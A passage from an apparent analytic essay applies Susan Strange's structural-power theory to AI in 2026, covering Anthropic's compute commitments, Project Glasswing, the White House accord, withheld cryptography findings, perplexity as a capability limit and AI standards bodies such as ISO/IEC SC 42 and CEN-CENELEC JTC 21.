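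The ratio needs some care because payments run to 2045 and $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or open to termination, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Without that $213.8 billion, the ratio is about ten. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments outside the total. Revenue was also twelve times higher than a year earlier, so a ratio based on one quarter will soon be out of date.

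For now, the suppliers have the stronger position. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed to computing even if customers make little use of its models. It can avoid long commitments by renting at short notice, but prices are much higher. It spent $5 billion on such computing in the third quarter and blamed this cost for much of its operating loss. Anthropic can hardly afford this alternative, much as oil states could refuse a concession only by going without the royalties.

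One of Anthropic's computing suppliers is also a competitor. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. InterCapital notes that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore take the capacity back for its own models, although it would give up $15 billion a year.

Customers collectively have power over Anthropic too. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which would pass some of its obligations on to them.

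Anthropic's debt is large enough to give it some power over its suppliers. It has promised about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business alone. If it could not pay, Google would have to find other tenants for a great deal of computing capacity, and Amazon would lose a large customer while its shares in Anthropic fell in value. This power is weaker while computing is scarce, because a supplier can rent the same machines to somebody else. In a slump it could not, and it might have to accept whatever terms Anthropic could still afford.

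Governments play a much smaller part here than they do in chips. Some own shares through sovereign funds, but the evidence does not show them setting the terms. Cloud companies and chip makers set the terms, and they have more power over credit than the AI developers they finance. The $895 billion that one developer has promised is the sum of many separate bargains, and nobody decided on the total. Strange might have seen this as authority that nobody holds, while Cohen could reply that customers and lenders govern Anthropic by deciding whether to stay.

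### Who gets protection first?

Strange thought states had kept their lead in security, so a company that decides who receives protection is a harder case for her theory. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. The company set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

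Anthropic's choice affected organisations that had never dealt with the company. Those it selected could start repairs early, while others had to wait for access or for someone else to repair the software they used. No government had to approve the list. The AI companies later made a similar decision when they restricted access to the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found.

Still, this power was limited, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The advantage was also short. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. An AI company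 may have only months before others can offer the same protection or pose the same threat, far less than the decades for which a feudal baron could keep his soldiers.

Anthropic and the US government came into conflict in two other episodes. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over the conditions for military use of its models, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bosoer takes this to suggest that companies may strengthen their home state abroad and still challenge its authority. Common Wealth reports that the Commerce Department later imposed a temporary ban on foreign use of some Anthropic models. Anthropic could therefore choose its users only within limits that the government could tighten. The ban is better evidence of state power than friendly meetings are, because a company that charges by usage has a strong reason to want foreign customers.

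### Does the White House accord show state power or company power?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

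The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. Each company now has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadline carries no penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January.

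One can read this as company power, because the companies accepted no legal duty, hire their own auditors, and may persuade the government that a law is unnecessary by promising to police themselves. On this reading, the arrangement resembles the private rules for digital money that Haggart and Germain describe.

The companies may also have signed because they feared something worse. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. The US government also controls chip exports and has already restricted who may use one signatory's models. If the companies signed with this in mind, the state changed their choices without issuing an order, which is how Strange expected structural power to work.

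Both readings predict that the companies will meet the December deadline, since hiring an auditor costs them very little, so meeting it will not settle the question. A better test would be an auditor finding a problem that was expensive to fix, such as one that required a company to delay a model while its competitors released theirs. If the company went ahead without consequences, or replaced the auditor, that would support the company reading. A delay would support the state reading only with evidence that the company feared losing a licence or a contract, or facing a binding law. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without any such rule, so a company may also delay a model for its own reasons.

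## Who decides what counts as knowledge about AI, and who sets its standards?

The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House accord need standards to check the companies against. Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January, but somebody also has to decide what counts as a dangerous ability, a sound test or a competent tester. In Strange's theory, making these decisions is an exercise of power in the knowledge structure. That structure has three levels: what people believe, what they know, and the channels through which they communicate those beliefs and that knowledge to some people and not to others.

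Strange thought scholars underrated the knowledge structure because power in it is diffuse and nobody can measure it. Power over knowledge often comes from withholding it, whereas power over security, production or credit comes mostly from providing something. People who share knowledge still have it, but it may be worth less, which is why insider traders keep their tips to themselves.

This power also depends more on consent than the other kinds do. People defer to an expert only if they believe that the expert's knowledge matters and that the expert has it.

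### The Church and the scientific state

Strange explains the role of belief by comparing two periods of European history. Medieval Christians cared greatly about reaching heaven and believed they needed the Church's help to get there. The Church controlled the sacred books and the Latin needed to read them. It could discipline a king by excommunicating him, and it used its authority to restrict moneylending and support "just" prices. It also persecuted heretics as rivals and let only bishops appoint bishops.

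The scientific state gradually replaced it. People came to believe that material life mattered, and that science improved it and made their nation safer. Governments founded scientific academies, took over education, and used patents to give inventors temporary monopolies. Businesses developed the telegraph and radio for their own purposes, but both eventually tightened governments' control over individuals.

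Strange concludes from this comparison that new technology changes power structures only if basic beliefs change too. The telegraph is good evidence that technology can leave authority where it was, but two periods are too few to show that a change of belief is always necessary. Elsewhere in the chapter, she argues that computers and satellites had already concentrated power in large corporations and in the United States while basic beliefs remained unsettled, which makes her claim harder to defend. She could reply that power had only changed hands within the old structure, since firms and governments still drew their authority from science. That would save the claim, but the claim would then depend on how one distinguishes a new structure from new people in charge of the old one.

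In Strange's view, an AI model that scientists and officials use as a tool need not change the knowledge structure much, however good it is. The structure would change more deeply if people accepted a model's answer as sufficient reason to believe something, without a human expert vouching for it.

### Does knowledge come before the other structures?

Haggart and Germain think beliefs have already changed. They divide power over knowledge into two forms, which they say Strange treated as one. Knowledge-regulation is control over how people create, spread and use knowledge. Knowledge-legitimation is the power to decide which knowledge counts as valid and who counts as an expert. A company that keeps its training methods secret is using knowledge-regulation. If governments then accept the company's own tests as proof that a model is safe, the company has the power of knowledge-legitimation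 too.

*The New Knowledge* (Haggart and Tusikov, 2023) describes a new belief that digital data can measure human behaviour objectively, which the media scholar José van Dijck calls "dataism". People who hold this belief think that a large dataset and the skill to analyse it are enough to enter finance, health or city planning. This raises the standing of programmers over economists and of companies over government departments. In the book's example from farming, manufacturers once made their money by selling sensors for tractors, but they can now earn more by almost giving the sensors away and selling access to the data.

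Haggart and Germain therefore give the knowledge structure priority over the other three. Their claim that the importance of each structure rises and falls is compatible with Strange's argument, since she denied only that any one of them always dominates. Their bolder claim is that legitimation is a different kind of power, because it also determines who counts as an expert on security, production and credit.

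That point is right, but it doesn't show that the knowledge structure takes priority over the others. Anthropic has knowledge that governments and businesses badly want, yet it still depends on lenders and suppliers for its computing capacity. They have to believe its forecasts, so legitimation affects credit. But if they stopped believing them, Anthropic could not buy the chips with its expertise. Haggart and Germain's own history supports this. They trace today's trade in knowledge to the 1994 TRIPS agreement, which made intellectual property rights enforceable worldwide. The United States demanded it as a condition of joining the World Trade Organization, so it used its power in trade to strengthen the knowledge structure. Strange's pyramid describes this relationship better than a ranking of the structures does.

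### Withholding a discovery

A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 shows how the power to deny knowledge works and how fragile it can be. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

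*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US government had known for months about AI companies' progress towards breaking encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) about their work. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing capacity. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused.

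The companies' statement announced no pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies restricted access to the research, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. So the government tried to stop the companies from producing certain knowledge, while the companies withheld what they had already produced from everyone else. The companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

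Strange's closest parallel is the Manhattan Project, in which the US government brought together physicists from several countries to build the atomic bomb, then kept exclusive control over their discoveries. In 2026, companies owned the discoveries in AI, and the government had to ask them for access. Strange anticipated this when she wrote that even the Pentagon's own systems could not operate without corporate know-how, and that this dependence would give companies more influence over policy.

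The government may have more power over companies than the word "ask" suggests, though. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". He names no source, but if he is right, a company that refuses a request about cryptography has to consider how the government will treat its next model.

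Neither the government nor the companies can rely on secrecy for long. A mathematician abroad could find these weaknesses without stealing anything or needing a spy like Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Two companies have already found some independently, and the companies point out that labs outside the United States are also doing research.

Secrecy can provide time to repair vulnerable systems. The NSA, a US spy agency, has told organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Other organisations must decide whether to pay for the same change, but they cannot see the evidence. They have to trust the two companies and the NSA, which is the kind of consent Strange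 had in mind.

### Who chooses the yardstick?

A second argument concerned legitimacy. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Enforcing a limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

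A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens in the passage and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token. If a model assigns every correct token a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, as though it were choosing at random among 20 options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because nobody has to judge whether an answer is good.

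Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer at the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model without breaching it.

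Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. Both the measure and the main objections to it thus came from companies that it would bind. This doesn't make either side wrong, but outsiders would struggle to take part. They need a model's token probabilities to calculate its perplexity, and a developer can withhold those for an unreleased model.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, expects authority to move from such insiders to whoever controls the checking of AI models. Because even developers cannot fully explain how their models reach an answer, governments increasingly rely on certificates, audits and required disclosures. Tran compares this with medicines, which regulators learned to approve through clinical trials without knowing exactly how each drug worked. The comparison is only partly fair, because a drug regulator can refuse a medicine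 if its maker withholds the trial data, while an AI auditor hired by the company has no such power.

### How committees write AI standards

Once people agree on a way of checking something, they can write it into a technical standard, which is an agreed specification or procedure that products or organisations follow. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies Strange's theory to AI and lists standards, finance, supply chains and cloud platforms among the places where structural power lies. Strange herself wrote only half a sentence about standards, noting that railways, steamships and the telegraph had required states to conform to some.

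The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies. They send experts, many of whom work for companies, to draft each standard over several years. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote, but a country that cannot afford to send experts has little say in what the draft contains.

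The United States and China both took an early interest in the committee. An American body runs its secretariat. Its first meeting took place in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. The United States leaves most of the drafting to companies, although in 2025 the Commerce Department told its AI centre to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. China plans more centrally. In 2024 its ministries called for more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026, and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones.

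Europe has attached legal consequences to its standards. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National bodies comment and vote on each draft, and larger countries' votes count for more. If the Commission accepts the final text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

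Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that its system meets general requirements such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard. The unelected committee that writes it therefore decides much of what the law means in practice.

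In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members, of whom 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. These figures show who was present to argue, though not whose arguments prevailed. The committee also needs the knowledge of engineers who build AI systems.

The Commission's original deadline for the standards was April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, was not released for public comment until that October. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. When the Commission proposed the delay, it cited the missing standards as a reason.

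### Standards that nobody voted on

Companies can also set a standard just by getting others to use their product. Haggart and Germain say that dominant American technology firms "lead by doing" and then press for laws that protect their position. Strange's example of grain futures is similar, as is her point that English gave American universities an advantage because professionals everywhere had come to use it. In *Susan Strange meets the everyday*, Arabi (2025) argues that ordinary people's routines continually shape structural power, and that scholars have hardly explored this source of it.

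CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, owes its position to routine use. Nvidia introduced it in 2006, and researchers have since written a huge number of programs with it. A laboratory that wants to switch to another maker's chips may have to rewrite and retest its code, so CUDA reinforces Nvidia's lead in chips. Nvidia owns the software and decides how it changes.

The Model Context Protocol is a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 for anyone to use, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. In December 2025, Anthropic handed it to a foundation it had set up with other companies. A business that has connected its database through the protocol can try a competitor's model without rebuilding the connection, which lowers the cost of leaving Anthropic. CUDA, by contrast, makes it more expensive to leave Nvidia.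 Both companies shaped how others work, but only Nvidia made others much more dependent on it, because it kept control of CUDA and sells the chips it runs on.

### Can institutions help weaker countries?

Strange had little patience with scholars who studied international organisations and rules without asking whose power they reflected. She thought states' rank in these bodies often reflected their importance in the world economy, though sometimes with distortions, such as voting rules that preserved an older balance of power. Gwynn notes that she treated trade rules as the "rulebooks" of the most powerful states, and that even Krasner and Keohane criticised her for disregarding international regimes.

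Gwynn argues in *Structural Power and International Regimes* (2019) that structures reflect the capabilities of those who created them but also generate new ones. A weaker state may be able to use a rule that it could never have imposed. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans likewise argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that the rules of these organisations can help to balance power, and they reject the view that the organisations are puppets of the great powers.

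*States and Markets* contains some good evidence for Gwynn's view. Strange describes Krasner's comparison of air and sea transport in developing countries. Since the 1920s, international law had let every state keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace. When colonies became independent they acquired this right, which gave them something to bargain with and assured them a place in the international airline business. They had no equivalent right in shipping, where private cartels kept many of them dependent.

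Standards bodies have given weaker states similar opportunities. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel were resisting two encryption methods that the NSA wanted ISO to approve, because they suspected the agency knew how to break them. ISO left both methods out of the standard. The NSA had far more expertise than its critics, but it needed their votes, and its expertise gave it no authority with them because they did not trust it.

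Tran sees an opportunity for South Korea, Singapore and India, which have advanced technology and ties to both the United States and China. They can delay choosing a side, align with each on different issues, or offer to translate between the two systems of rules. Translating would be valuable if Washington and Beijing needed a certifier both could trust. These countries are fairly strong, however, and the argument applies less to a state with neither laboratories nor auditors.

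The EU's AI Act is a mixed test of Gwynn's argument because any influence it has over American companies could come from the law itself or from the European market. Europe has few leading AI developers, which might point to the law. Strange's simpler explanation, which she applied to the United States, was that foreign companies had too much to lose by staying out of such a large, rich market under one set of laws. The EU also has such a market, so if American companies follow its rules to keep their European customers, they are responding to economic strength.

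The drafting of the standards is better evidence for Gwynn. ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, which JTC 21 could have adopted. But that standard is built around an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights, so the committee began writing a separate standard for quality management. Companies and consultancies supplied most of the committee's members, but the law gave people who wanted stronger protection an argument they would not have had in a purely commercial negotiation. The law could not make the committee finish on time, and the postponement gives developers another 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system, before the duties for high-risk systems apply.
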